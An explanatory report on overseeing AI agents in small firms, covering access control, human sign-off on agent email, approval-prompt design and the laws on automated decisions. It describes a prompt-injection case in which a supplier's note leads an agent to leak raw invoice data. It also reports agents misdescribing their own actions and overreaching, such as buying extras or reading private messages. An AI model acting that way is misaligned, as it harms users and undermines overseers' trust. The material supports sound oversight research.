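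When an employee leaves, a firm without central control has to revoke access at each service separately. Closing the administrator's email account might stop the agent from reading mail but leave it connected to the purchasing account. An agent with its own identity keeps running after its owner leaves. The firm should therefore identify which agents the person set up, and either close each one or give it a new owner who reviews its permissions as if the agent were new.

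### Agents that nobody approved

These measures depend on the firm knowing about the agent. An employee with a $20 subscription can connect a personal agent to a work mailbox in a few minutes, and may see this as no different from installing a better calendar. The AEPD compares the problem to staff bringing their own phones, and then their own chatbots, to work. It calls the new version "BYOAgentic", for "Build Your Own Agentic", and worries that tools that seem to work with little effort will tempt unqualified staff to deploy agents outside the organisation's policies. Okta's *Cross App Access extends MCP to bring enterprise-grade security* also describes connections that administrators cannot see, some with fixed credentials. Okta sells a remedy, but its description fits what MCP's standard arrangement allows.

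An agent in a personal account is worse for the firm than an unapproved agent in a company account, because the firm can't control its settings and gets no log from it. What the agent has remembered about suppliers and colleagues also stays in the employee's account after the employee leaves. Hennis reports that the AEPD, in the section of the Spanish guide on work, tells employees to use only assistants that their organisation has authorised and not to connect work email or documents to a personal AI account. Hennis adds that somebody must then decide which assistants qualify. Administrators also need a way to find out which agents the firm has authorised, or a ban on unauthorised ones is of little use to them.

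Technical settings can help enforce the rule. A service that supports the MCP extension can require it, so that agent software can connect only through the employer's identity provider. Employees then no longer pick an account during set-up, which also makes them less likely to link a personal account to a work tool by mistake. For connectors that don't use MCP, the administrator of the firm's mail system may be able to stop staff from giving outside apps access without approval.

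These settings are much weaker against an agent that uses a browser. If it signs in with the employee's saved password or moves the cursor on the employee's screen, the mail service handles it as an ordinary user. Sign-in records might reveal an agent running on its own cloud computer, because the login would come from an unfamiliar place, but they would show nothing unusual about an agent on the employee's laptop. In those cases, the firm relies mainly on staff to follow the rule.

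Staff are more likely to use the approved route if it is quick. The Model Context Protocol project observes that repeated authorisation slows adoption and pushes people towards "brittle workarounds", and a three-week wait for a connector would probably do the same. Before blocking anything, the firm could ask everyone to list the agents they already use and promise that nobody will get in trouble for answering. Otherwise it may block an unapproved agent and find out what the agent was doing only when that work stops.

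## What should a person check before an agent's message is sent?

Access limits determine whether an agent can send email. If it can, the firm also has to decide which messages a person should read before the agent sends them, and what that person should check.

An agent can leave an email at one of three stages. A draft stays in the mailbox, where the administrator can change or delete it. A queued message is complete, including recipients and attachments, and is waiting for sign-off. Sign-off is approval by a named person with authority over the matter before a message or decision becomes final. A sent message has left the firm and can't be taken back.

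The simplest queue needs no special software. The firm lets the agent save drafts but not send them, and the administrator presses the send button. With delayed sending, by contrast, a message leaves after, say, ten minutes unless somebody stops it, so it goes out unread if the administrator is away.

### Which messages need sign-off?

A confirmation to a colleague, such as a note that the meeting room is free from two o'clock, can go without sign-off. The colleague will ask if something looks odd, and a mistake usually costs one more message. A person should sign off any message that does one of the following:

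- Commits the firm. Accepting a delivery date counts, even if the price stays the same.
- Reaches the public. By the time the firm corrects a post, strangers may have copied it.
- Answers a complaint. A friendly apology may admit a fault that nobody has investigated.
- Concerns money, including a payment reminder or a query about an invoice.
- Affects a person's standing, such as a reference or a remark about someone's absences.

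Someone other than the administrator should sign off some messages. A new price may need a director's approval, and a reply about a colleague's absence should go to whoever handles staff matters.

UVM's wider rule requires staff to review any agent output that could affect a person or relates to one. Read literally, that includes the note about the meeting room. A small firm can reasonably limit the rule to matters such as health, pay, conduct and job prospects.

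Sorting messages by type is risky because one message can belong to two types. "Confirmed for Friday, and the new prices are fine" is both a confirmation and a commitment. The agent is a poor judge of this because the same model that wrote the commitment would have to detect it. The firm can instead let a message go out without a person's approval only if it uses fixed wording, with blanks for details such as a time or a room, and goes to an address on a list. Ordinary software can check both conditions, and all other messages wait for approval.

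### Five checks, in order

For a queued message, the person signing off should work through these steps:

1. Read the final text, including the subject line and any earlier messages quoted underneath. A polite two-line reply may carry a thread in which colleagues discussed the most the firm would pay. The agent's own summary is no substitute. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents and found that the most frequent error was a mismatch between what an agent listed and what it did. One agent listed a click on 4 July as the start of a trip, while the screenshot showed 9 July.
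2. Check every recipient, including people copied in and the members of any group address. Names alone are not enough, as Shane Mac found when his bank report went to the wrong "Exec-team".
3. Open the attachments. A file name gives little idea of what the agent put in the file.
4. Trace each factual claim to its source. If the email says "as agreed on Monday", the approval prompt should link to Monday's message. If the software finds no source, the prompt should show that, so that the reviewer can look for one or delete the claim.
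5. Consider the effect of sending. The reviewer needs to know what the firm will have promised, what the recipient will probably do next and whether a second message could put things right. This check comes last because it depends on the other four.

Any warning should come first. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which sets out design rules for the software around an agent's model, puts that software's own warning above the agent's words because a model can give a calm reason for a dangerous command. It also describes a user who approves a flagged request from a notification. A phone notification about an email should therefore open the full message and have no "Allow" button of its own.

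### What an approval covers

EU payment rules offer a strict model for this check. Under *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the payer must see the amount and the payee, and any change to either invalidates the code that authorises the payment. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, notes that the rules don't specify how to identify the payee, but that an account number is one way. The equivalent for email is the full address, since two contacts can have the same display name.

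Approval of an email should cover one exact text, one list of recipients and one set of attachments. The software could compute a short code from all three when the administrator approves, compute it again just before sending, and hold the message if the codes differ. Even a corrected typo would then need fresh approval. That is inconvenient, but otherwise somebody has to decide which changes are too small to matter, and even a small change, such as "can" to "can't", can reverse the meaning.

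Each answer must also apply to one specific request. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* warns against software that keeps a single "current request", because a user's answer can then apply to a request the user never saw. The administrator might press "Send" just as a second message replaces the first on the screen. The software can prevent this by numbering each request and rejecting any answer whose number is unknown or already used.

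If nobody answers an approval request, the message should not be sent. In the design rules, the software never answers a request automatically, and stopping the agent withdraws every open request, so a late answer has no effect. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* covers five systems on this point, and four of them wait indefinitely for an answer. Nothing is sent while they wait, but the administrator may return from leave and approve a message proposing a delivery date that has already passed. An expiry time, such as the end of the working day, prevents this. When a request expires, the software should tell the agent that nobody answered. If it reports a refusal instead, the agent may rewrite a good message and try again.

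### What products ask their users

Wang, Li and Tian surveyed 59 papers, 21 products and 26 security plug-ins available by April 2026 in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Fifteen of the products and four of the plug-ins could pause and ask the user to approve an action, while only five of the papers proposed such a mechanism. The table lists the choices they found, with a suggestion for email in the last column.

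| Design choice | What the surveyed designs do | What suits an email |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | A single command or tool call (most products), a batch of actions, a plan, a change to a file, or wider access | The finished message |
| How finely | Per command, per tool, per plan, once per session, or according to risk | Per message |
| When the agent asks | Before every action, before actions outside a sealed-off area, before risky or listed actions, or when its confidence is low | Whenever the firm's rules require sign-off |
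| Which options the user has | Allow or refuse, sometimes with "always allow", editing or comments | Send, edit, or refuse with a reason |
| How much the user sees | No context, the raw command, an explanation of the risk, a comparison of old and new text, a plan, or a summary that opens to show more | Everything in the five checks |

The surveyed products gave users the least information about the actions for which they most often requested approval. ChatGPT's actions and the agent Manus asked for approval with no context by default, and the coding agent Claude Code showed the raw command. Products showed more, such as a comparison of old and new text, when asking users to approve a file change or a plan, which they did less often. An email should be easier to display than a command because it is already text that an office worker can read.

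"Always allow" is the most common way to cut the number of prompts, but Wang and colleagues consider it the worst for security over time, because every click permanently widens what the agent may do. If the administrator clicks it on a harmless reply to a supplier, the agent could accept a price rise in its next reply to that supplier without asking. After interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) advise designers in *Let the Agent Do It?* not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may be tired.

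Salerno and colleagues also recommend distinguishing between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. With a single "Refuse" button, the administrator can't specify whether they mean "don't send this" or "don't negotiate prices with suppliers".

The survey relies on public documents, so it may have missed some mechanisms. It also predates Muse and dots, which makes it a better guide to the range of designs than to what any one product does now.

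### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

An approval prompt may describe the next action exactly and still leave out what makes it wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A supplier's note contains a prompt injection, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called "report.csv", then asks to send it to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the tool, and the file name looks ordinary. A reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the file with the step that created it and the user's original restriction.

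The researchers designed a prompt that connects the restriction to the action under review. It quotes the restriction word for word, gives the exact file and recipient, and states the combined effect, beginning "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The reviewer can open the records behind that statement. The prompt leaves the reviewer to judge whether the action breaks the rule. The facts come from a separate recorder, because the agent's own account may be wrong. The recorder's software checks again if the details change after review. This precaution is based on Yang Wang's research into cases where an agent carries out a different action from the one the user approved.

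Eighty unpaid volunteers tested four kinds of prompt, with 20 people using each. Every participant made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests, for 960 in all.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
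| The details, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging the same facts around their effect lowered harmful approvals by another 8.3 percentage points, but this further reduction is uncertain. After adjustment, it was an estimated 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The arrangement made no difference when the harm depended on a link across several steps, as participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with either display.

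The volunteers also approved fewer legitimate requests, so part of the gain may reflect general caution. Half the requests they saw were harmful, a far higher share than an office worker would see, which may have made them more alert. Even so, a firm can act on the clearest finding at little cost by showing the reviewer the exact message and the original instruction.

The statement of combined effect is harder to provide because the software has to record which files the agent used to make each new one. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues found that their software caught 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and flagged the other six as lacking the evidence to judge. A wrong statement could mislead a reviewer more than no statement, so the link to the records matters. Without such software, the administrator has to open and check the attachment.

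### Checking before the task is finished

If the administrator asks an agent to email 30 suppliers and checks only the finished messages, an error in the first step may have made all 30 wrong. Checking every step would take about as long as writing the emails by hand.

Zhou and colleagues' method schedules checks to minimise expected time. Suppose that each step of a ten-step task has a 90% chance of being right and that an error spoils everything after it. The whole task then has about a 35% chance of being right (0.9^10). The first five steps have about a 59% chance of all being right (0.9^5), so a check after step five finds an error about 41% of the time, before the agent builds five more steps on it. For each possible checkpoint, the method adds the time the check takes to the expected time for finding and correcting any mistake made since the last check and redoing the affected work.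 It then works backwards from the final step to find the fastest schedule.

In one study, 48 people from a university community supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with checks along the way and once with a single check at the end, plus one trial in which the agent made no error. In the other trials, the agent's mistakes came early, in the middle or late.

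Checks along the way cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Nearly all of the saving came from early errors, where the time fell by about 29%. The time fell by about 2% with errors in the middle and rose by 4.5% with late errors. These figures come from one kind of schedule and an agent with a fixed error rate. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a more reliable agent would need fewer checks.

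The best times to check the mailing are probably after the agent has compiled the list of suppliers and after it has written the first message. These checks don't replace sign-off before sending. Every schedule in the study included a check at the end. The researchers measured only time, but a mistake in the last step of a mailing could reach 30 suppliers. The researchers suggest compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

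### An email to a supplier

Suppose the administrator tells the agent, "Move Thursday's chairs to Friday. Don't share other suppliers' prices." The supplier, an invented company called Marlow Seating, offers Friday for an extra £45. The agent writes a reply, attaches a spreadsheet of the order and shows this prompt:

> Send email to Marlow Seating? The agent will confirm the new delivery date. [Allow] [Always allow] [Refuse]

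All of it is true, but it leaves out the charge and the attachment. A better prompt for the same email would contain the following:

| Part of the prompt | What the administrator sees |
|---|---|
| Warning | This message accepts a charge. The attachment contains data about other suppliers. |
| Original request | "Move Thursday's chairs to Friday. Don't share other suppliers' prices." |
| Full text | "Friday is fine, and we accept the £45 charge as usual. The order is attached." |
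| Recipients | Priya Shah, at her full address, which is on the supplier list. Copied to Marlow's sales group, members unknown. |
| Attachment | Chair order, two sheets. The agent copied the second from "Quotes", which lists three other suppliers' prices. |
| Sources | Friday and £45: Priya Shah's email, Monday, 10:14. "As usual": no source found. |
| Effect | The firm agrees to pay £45, and Marlow's sales staff see their competitors' prices. Nobody can recall the message. |
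| Choices | Send this version. Edit. Refuse this message. Refuse, and stop discussing charges with this supplier. |
| Expiry | 4 p.m. today. Without an answer, the message stays unsent. |

The administrator would probably delete the second sheet, the sales group and the words "as usual". The software would then ask for approval of the edited version. If the administrator isn't authorized to accept the charge, the request should go to someone who is.

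A longer prompt takes more time to read. Reviewing 20 requests a day would take about 11 minutes with the fullest prompt and 5.5 minutes with the shortest, based on the median times in the study by Hossain and colleagues. The firm can save more time by sending routine messages without sign-off than by shortening the prompt for messages that need sign-off.

### Telling the recipient

A supplier may want to know whether an agent wrote a message and whether anyone read it before it went out. Current law deals mainly with live conversations and published text, and much ordinary email is neither.

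Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The provider is the company that offers the system under its own name, such as OpenAI in the case of a dot. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), this duty covers everyone who interacts with the system, whoever is using it. That would include a supplier who never chose to deal with an agent. The administrator's firm is a deployer, an organisation that uses the system under its own authority. It would take on the provider's duty only if it developed an agent, or had one developed, and put it into service under its own name.

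It is less clear whether email counts as direct interaction. *EU AI Act Update*, from the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains that "direct" means in real time or nearly so. An agent that answers suppliers within seconds may well qualify, while a message that waits three hours for sign-off probably doesn't. An agent acting autonomously must also disclose whom it is acting for, and repeat this at key steps such as authorisation. Calling it an "assistant" or putting a notice in the terms and conditions is not enough.

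Deployers who publish AI-generated text to inform the public about a matter of public interest, such as consumer safety, must label it as AI-generated unless a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility. Stephenson Harwood adds that a cursory check doesn't count, and that any material change by AI after sign-off removes the exception. If an agent materially changes a safety notice after a director has approved it, the deployer must label the notice or have someone review it again. Breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover.

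A provider's terms may go further than the law. Salesforce's *Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) requires customers to tell people when they are interacting directly with an automated system, including its Agentforce agents, unless there is a human in the loop. It also forbids customers to pass off generated content as human work. Having a person approve the message may satisfy the first rule, but a line such as "I wrote this myself" would still break the second. Stanford asks staff to disclose what an agent did whenever it significantly influenced a piece of work, a decision or a process, and to document how people reviewed it.

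For the administrator's firm, the simplest rule is to label every message that nobody read before it went out. A line such as "Our AI agent sent this message for the firm. Reply to reach the office administrator" identifies the sender and gives the supplier a person to contact. When somebody has read and approved a routine email, it can go out under that person's name, as a letter drafted by a secretary does. For replies to complaints and messages about personal matters, the firm should either disclose that an agent wrote the message or have a person write it, because people may feel deceived if they later learn that an agent wrote an apology.

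## Which decisions must a person make?

A check before sending can confirm that an email refusing a refund has the right recipient, accurate facts and no stray attachments, but not that the agent should have been the one to refuse.

An agent makes a decision when it settles something for someone, for example by refusing a refund, rejecting a job applicant or closing a case. A practical test is whether that person would have to appeal, complain or apply again to get a different result. Sending a customer a refusal is a decision, and so is marking their complaint as resolved, even if the agent notifies nobody. Saving a draft refusal is not, because it changes nothing for the customer.

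An agent's decision can affect someone other than the person who made the request. In the Australian gym case, the user asked only for a booking, but the agent took another customer off a waiting list.

### How small steps decide a matter

Suppose the administrator's firm advertises a job and 200 people apply. The agent sets aside 60 applications that don't mention two years' experience, ranks the other 140 and shows the directors the top ten. The directors read those ten carefully, interview four and appoint one. They chose from only ten applicants, because the agent had already rejected the other 190 without anyone at the firm opening their applications.

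These steps can reject a candidate without looking like a rejection, because filtering resembles tidying and any list has to end somewhere. Candidates who are left out don't get the job, whether or not the agent sends them a refusal. One who wrote "in this role since 2023" may have been removed with the first 60 because the agent was looking for a number of years.

The firm can find decisions like these by asking which step ruled out each rejected applicant. The filter ruled out 60 applicants, and the cut-off at ten ruled out another 130.

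Advice can also turn into a decision without anyone changing a setting. The Government of Canada warns that staff under work pressure may start to treat an agent's rankings or summaries as decisions, which it describes as one form of "automation drift". It suggests that human experts occasionally do the agent's task by hand and compare the results. For example, a director could rank 20 of the applications before seeing the agent's ranking.

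### The EU's rule and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and that have legal effects for that person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

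The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the EU and usually called SCHUFA, after a German credit agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

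The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that people would lose their protection under a narrower reading, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the bank's decision and the bank could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

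The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody objects. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health information, face tighter limits.

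An agent that ranks applicants for a director is in much the same position as SCHUFA if the director nearly always follows the ranking. The parallel is not exact, because one firm controls both the ranking and the appointment, whereas SCHUFA's scores were used by separate lenders. The judgment also leaves open how heavily someone must rely on a score, and a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that the ruling rests on a factual finding about what lenders did. Still, a director's signature alone is unlikely to count as human involvement. The EU data protection authorities' guidelines on automated decisions say that a person who routinely applies the system's result, without any real influence on it, does not count.

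Breaches can be expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links an €825 million fine for Uber to Article 22.

The existing Article 22 still applies, but its text may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the European Commission's proposed amendments would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early draft from the member states dropped that change. The Council of the EU (2026), where the member states' governments negotiate, included a narrower clarification in its May 2026 draft, which says that an automated decision may be necessary for a contract even if a human could also have taken it. That would make the contract exception easier to use. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the governments agreed their position in October, but that Parliament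 will probably not settle its own until February 2027.

### Other laws, other triggers

Other laws place the duty at different points, and some apply even when a person makes the final decision.

| Rule | What triggers the duty | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, taken without meaningful human involvement | Intervene when the affected person asks, consider that person's arguments and reconsider the decision |
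| EU: AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk AI system, such as one for filtering job applications or grading students | Understand the system's limits, interpret its output, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it |
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A federal department's use of a system to make or support an administrative decision about someone's rights, privileges or interests | Make the final decision at the upper two of four impact levels; at the lower two, the system may decide |
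| Colorado: privacy rules | A consumer's request to opt out of profiling used for decisions on matters such as loans, housing or insurance | Consider the data or output meaningfully and change the outcome, if the company wants to refuse the request because a human is involved |
| Illinois: Human Rights Act | An employer's use of AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion or dismissal | Nothing specific; the employer must give notice and must not discriminate |

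The British rule, in force since February 2026, largely reverses the older approach. An organisation may now automate most of its significant decisions, provided it tells the people affected and lets them respond, get human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data. Those conditions would apply if an agent in the UK read notes about sick leave to decide who could work from home.

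Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. In May 2026, the EU agreed on a new timetable for high-risk systems, including those used in education and employment, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The National Law Review gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

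When the duties start, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, and the organisation using it must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act exempts some systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks, but never one that profiles people. An agent that ranks applicants by their likely performance is profiling them, so the firm could not claim the exemption by describing the ranking as preparatory.

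The effect of adding a person therefore depends on the law. Under the GDPR and the British Act, a decision with real human involvement falls outside the special rules for automated decisions. The duties in the AI Act and Canada's directive still apply, because they also cover systems that support a human's decision.

Canada's directive sets four levels based on how serious an effect is and how long it lasts. A brief, reversible effect belongs at the first level and an irreversible one at the fourth. The directive binds federal departments, not private firms, but a firm could use the same approach.

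California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, prohibit discrimination through automated systems and require employers to keep the related records for four years. The state's privacy regulations will impose duties from 1 January 2027 on larger businesses that let technology replace human judgment in significant decisions, including those on jobs, housing and education. Under the privacy regulations, human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

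### What makes involvement meaningful

These definitions, together with university rules, suggest that a person has really made a decision only if they had the authority to change the outcome, access to the facts, and enough time, and their reasons were recorded.

Authority means being able to disagree without special permission. A clerk who can accept the agent's recommendation with one click but needs a manager's consent to depart from it only has the authority to agree. The office administrator can't decide whom the firm hires, so the administrator's approval of a shortlist would add little, even after a careful reading.

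Access to the facts means seeing the original application or complaint as well as the agent's summary. United States University's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* requires the person responsible for a high-impact decision to review the relevant source information and consider context the model did not have. For example, a manager may know that a courier lost a week's parcels, which makes a customer's unlikely story believable. A score without an explanation is hard to review. The bank in the SCHUFA case could have disagreed with the score, but it could not check how SCHUFA had calculated it.

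None of the laws above sets a minimum time for review, though a person without time can't use the other powers. A director who gives one hour to the 140 ranked applications has about 26 seconds for each. Under Canada's guide, departments should plan how much oversight an agent will need and how to staff it, and allow for fatigue. A small firm can plan by multiplying the number of decisions a week by the minutes it takes to read each one fairly. If that comes to more time than anyone has, the firm should give the agent fewer decisions to prepare.

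A reviewer's reasons should be specific to the case. "The job involves driving and the applicant has no licence" gives the applicant something to correct if it is wrong, but "Agreed with the agent" could be written in any file. United States University wants its records to identify what the AI contributed, who reviewed it, the final action, any material override and the notice given. Such a record lets someone else check later whether the stated reason matches the file, though it can't prove that the reviewer thought hard.

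All of this has to happen before the decision takes effect, because a person who first looks at a refusal after the customer has received it is handling an appeal rather than making the original decision.

### A ban on final decisions, or a right of appeal?

Universities tend to keep final decisions for people. At United States University, AI may inform but not independently make final decisions on many matters, including admissions, financial aid, grading, disability accommodations and student conduct. Columbia University has a broader rule that automated systems should never make final determinations about individuals without human involvement. The rule makes no exception for trivial matters and doesn't define "involvement".

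Even the longer list may have exceptions. Elsewhere in its policy, United States University includes autonomous high-impact decisions among the uses that its AI committee can allow through a narrow, written exception, though no exception can waive due process.

Other rules allow a system to make a decision as long as the person affected can turn to a human afterwards. The British Act does this for most decisions, and the GDPR does it within its exceptions. California's privacy regulations generally let people opt out of automated decisions, but a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the result. The DTA wants authorised staff to be able to stop an agent, but this doesn't replace an appeal, because stopping the agent doesn't reverse a refusal it has already made.

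The main argument for appeals is that they save staff time. If an agent settles 1,000 small matters a month and 30 people object, staff can spend their time on those 30. If a person must decide all 1,000, staff may just click through them in a hurry, which protects nobody and lets the organisation claim that a human decided.

Appeals, however, help only people who know about a decision and have the time and confidence to challenge it. The 190 applicants would not know that an agent had filtered them out, and by the time one of them asked, the firm would have filled the post. People who depend on the organisation, such as employees or students, may also hesitate to complain. The number of appeals is a poor measure of errors because it leaves out people who give up.

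A right of appeal is enough when the agent tells the person affected about the decision, the loss is small, and a human can correct the decision before it causes further harm. In other cases, a person should decide before the agent acts. United States University requires both a human decision and a right of appeal for high-impact decisions, which is sensible because human reviewers also make mistakes.

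Many organisations can reduce the work of human review by letting the agent approve requests within a limit and having a person handle any that might be refused. This suits requests that don't compete with one another, but it fails for jobs, waiting lists and other scarce places, where approving one person means refusing another.

### A refund of 40 dollars

If a customer tells an online shop that a $40 lamp arrived cracked and asks for a refund, the shop's AI agent can pay it without a person's approval. The shop may lose $40 to a dishonest customer, but a monthly cap limits such losses.

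Refusing a refund is harder to classify. Losing $40 does not significantly affect most people, but Article 22 also covers legal effects, with no minimum sum. A buyer may have a legal right to a refund for faulty goods. The refusal does not remove that right, although many customers will act as if it did. The AI Act does not list refunds as a high-risk use, and California does not treat them as significant decisions.

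The shop can cheaply avoid most of the legal argument by having a person review proposed refusals. At $30 an hour, a five-minute review costs $2.50. The agent could still refuse by itself on a plain ground, such as a change-of-mind return requested two months after the 30-day return period ended, as long as the message states the ground and offers a review by a named team. A claim that the goods were faulty should go to a person before the agent refuses it. So should any case where the agent suspects fraud, because an honest customer would struggle to answer an unexplained suspicion.

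### A shortlist of job applicants

A person must decide which job applicants to shortlist and which to leave out. Losing the chance of a job is a significant effect, and an appeal usually comes too late. Recruiting is also named in both the GDPR's examples of such decisions and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

The firm of forty people has time to do this properly. At three minutes each, 200 applications take ten hours, which is not much for choosing a colleague who may stay for years. The agent can still save time by putting qualifications and dates into a table, with each entry linked to its source in the application. It can also point out missing documents and ask the applicants for them. It should not score applicants or hide any of them from the directors.

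If an employer receives too many applications to read them all, say 5,000, it could screen them by a requirement that takes little judgment to check, such as a licence legally required for the job, and have a person confirm each exclusion, which takes seconds. If too many applications remain, it can ask for less in the first round, perhaps two short answers that staff can read quickly.

Checking a sample of the rejected applications is useful but does not replace these steps. If the agent wrongly rejected 10 of the 190, a random sample of 20 would have about a 68% chance of including at least one of them. Finding one would tell the firm that something was wrong with its filter. If the sample included none, all ten good candidates would remain rejected without a person having made a decision about them.

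### A student's extension request

Holding a request for human approval can have the same effect as refusing it. Suppose a student with flu asks on Sunday evening for three more days on an essay due at nine on Monday morning, and the instructor is already asleep. If the agent waits for approval, the deadline passes and the student is effectively denied the extension, at least until someone reverses the late penalty.

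An instructor could publish a rule to the whole class that lets the agent grant a first extension of up to three days to anyone who asks. The instructor would then have made the judgment in advance, and the agent would only apply it. Columbia's wording is unclear about whether this counts as human involvement. The arrangement seems reasonable as long as the rule requires no judgment about the student. If the agent had to decide whether a student really had the flu, the instructor would no longer be making the decision.

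The agent should never refuse a request itself. It should send anything else, including a second request or a request for a longer delay, to the instructor and suspend the late penalty until the instructor replies. A request that mentions a disability should go to the staff who handle accommodations. United States University lists accommodations among the decisions that AI may not make alone. Its policy does not specifically mention extensions, but it treats an agent that sends messages or changes records as at least high-impact and requires explicit approval for each type of action. An instructor there could not connect a personal agent to the course mailbox and let it grant extensions without that approval.

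## Do people catch an agent's mistakes when asked to approve its actions?

An approval rule protects a firm only if the approver notices when something is wrong. In recent tests, the share of harmful actions that people stopped ranged from about one in seven to about two in three. The share seems to depend more on what people were shown and how often something was wrong than on who they were.

### One dangerous command per session

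One of these tests used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for a long time asked users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

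Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. With so many people, chance could move that figure by only about two percentage points either way.

Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention when they face many approval prompts, most of them harmless. But each tester met only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Knowing how the vendor chose when to make the swap would help settle this, but Anthropic doesn't explain it.

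The testers worked in an environment set up for the study. Programmers working on their own projects have more reason to read a prompt, because their own files are at stake, and they know better which files matter. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and people usually take more care when watched. It is hard to know which effect was larger. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated review, which did far better on the same commands. Willison (2026) wants more independent evidence for some of Anthropic's other claims but readily believes that constant confirmation requests fail to keep people safe.

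### What a 97% approval rate shows

In ordinary use, Claude Code users accept 97% of approval prompts. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes such a high rate as a sign that many people click without reading.

The approval rate alone can't prove that. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who refuses only the harmful ones will approve 99.9% of prompts, which is more than Claude Code's users do. Override rates for medical alerts are ambiguous in the same way. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites studies in which clinicians overrode more than 90% of some medication alerts. Many of those alerts were false, so clinicians were right to override them, but the paper also warns that overriding can become a habit that carries over to true alerts.

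How the same users treat plans is a better clue. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before starting work. Part of the difference is that people can find a plan unsatisfactory for many reasons other than danger. Still, they evidently do read and push back when they are asked once, before the work starts, about what they want done.

Many users avoid approval prompts. As of June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for commands, and many of these permissions were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

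Experience seems to have the same effect. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic analysis in which new users let everything run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting it. That suits programming, where a user can often restore the previous version of a file, better than it suits the office administrator's agent, because interrupting the agent can't undo an email it has already sent.

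### Eighteen actions in plain language

Yan tested people who resemble the administrator more closely. The 113 participants lived in the United States, and none had a professional software background. Each supervised an agent that attempted 18 actions during a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Eleven were needed to do what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Participants saw a plain-language description of each action, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

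One group of 34 people had to allow or deny each of the agent's actions. They blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

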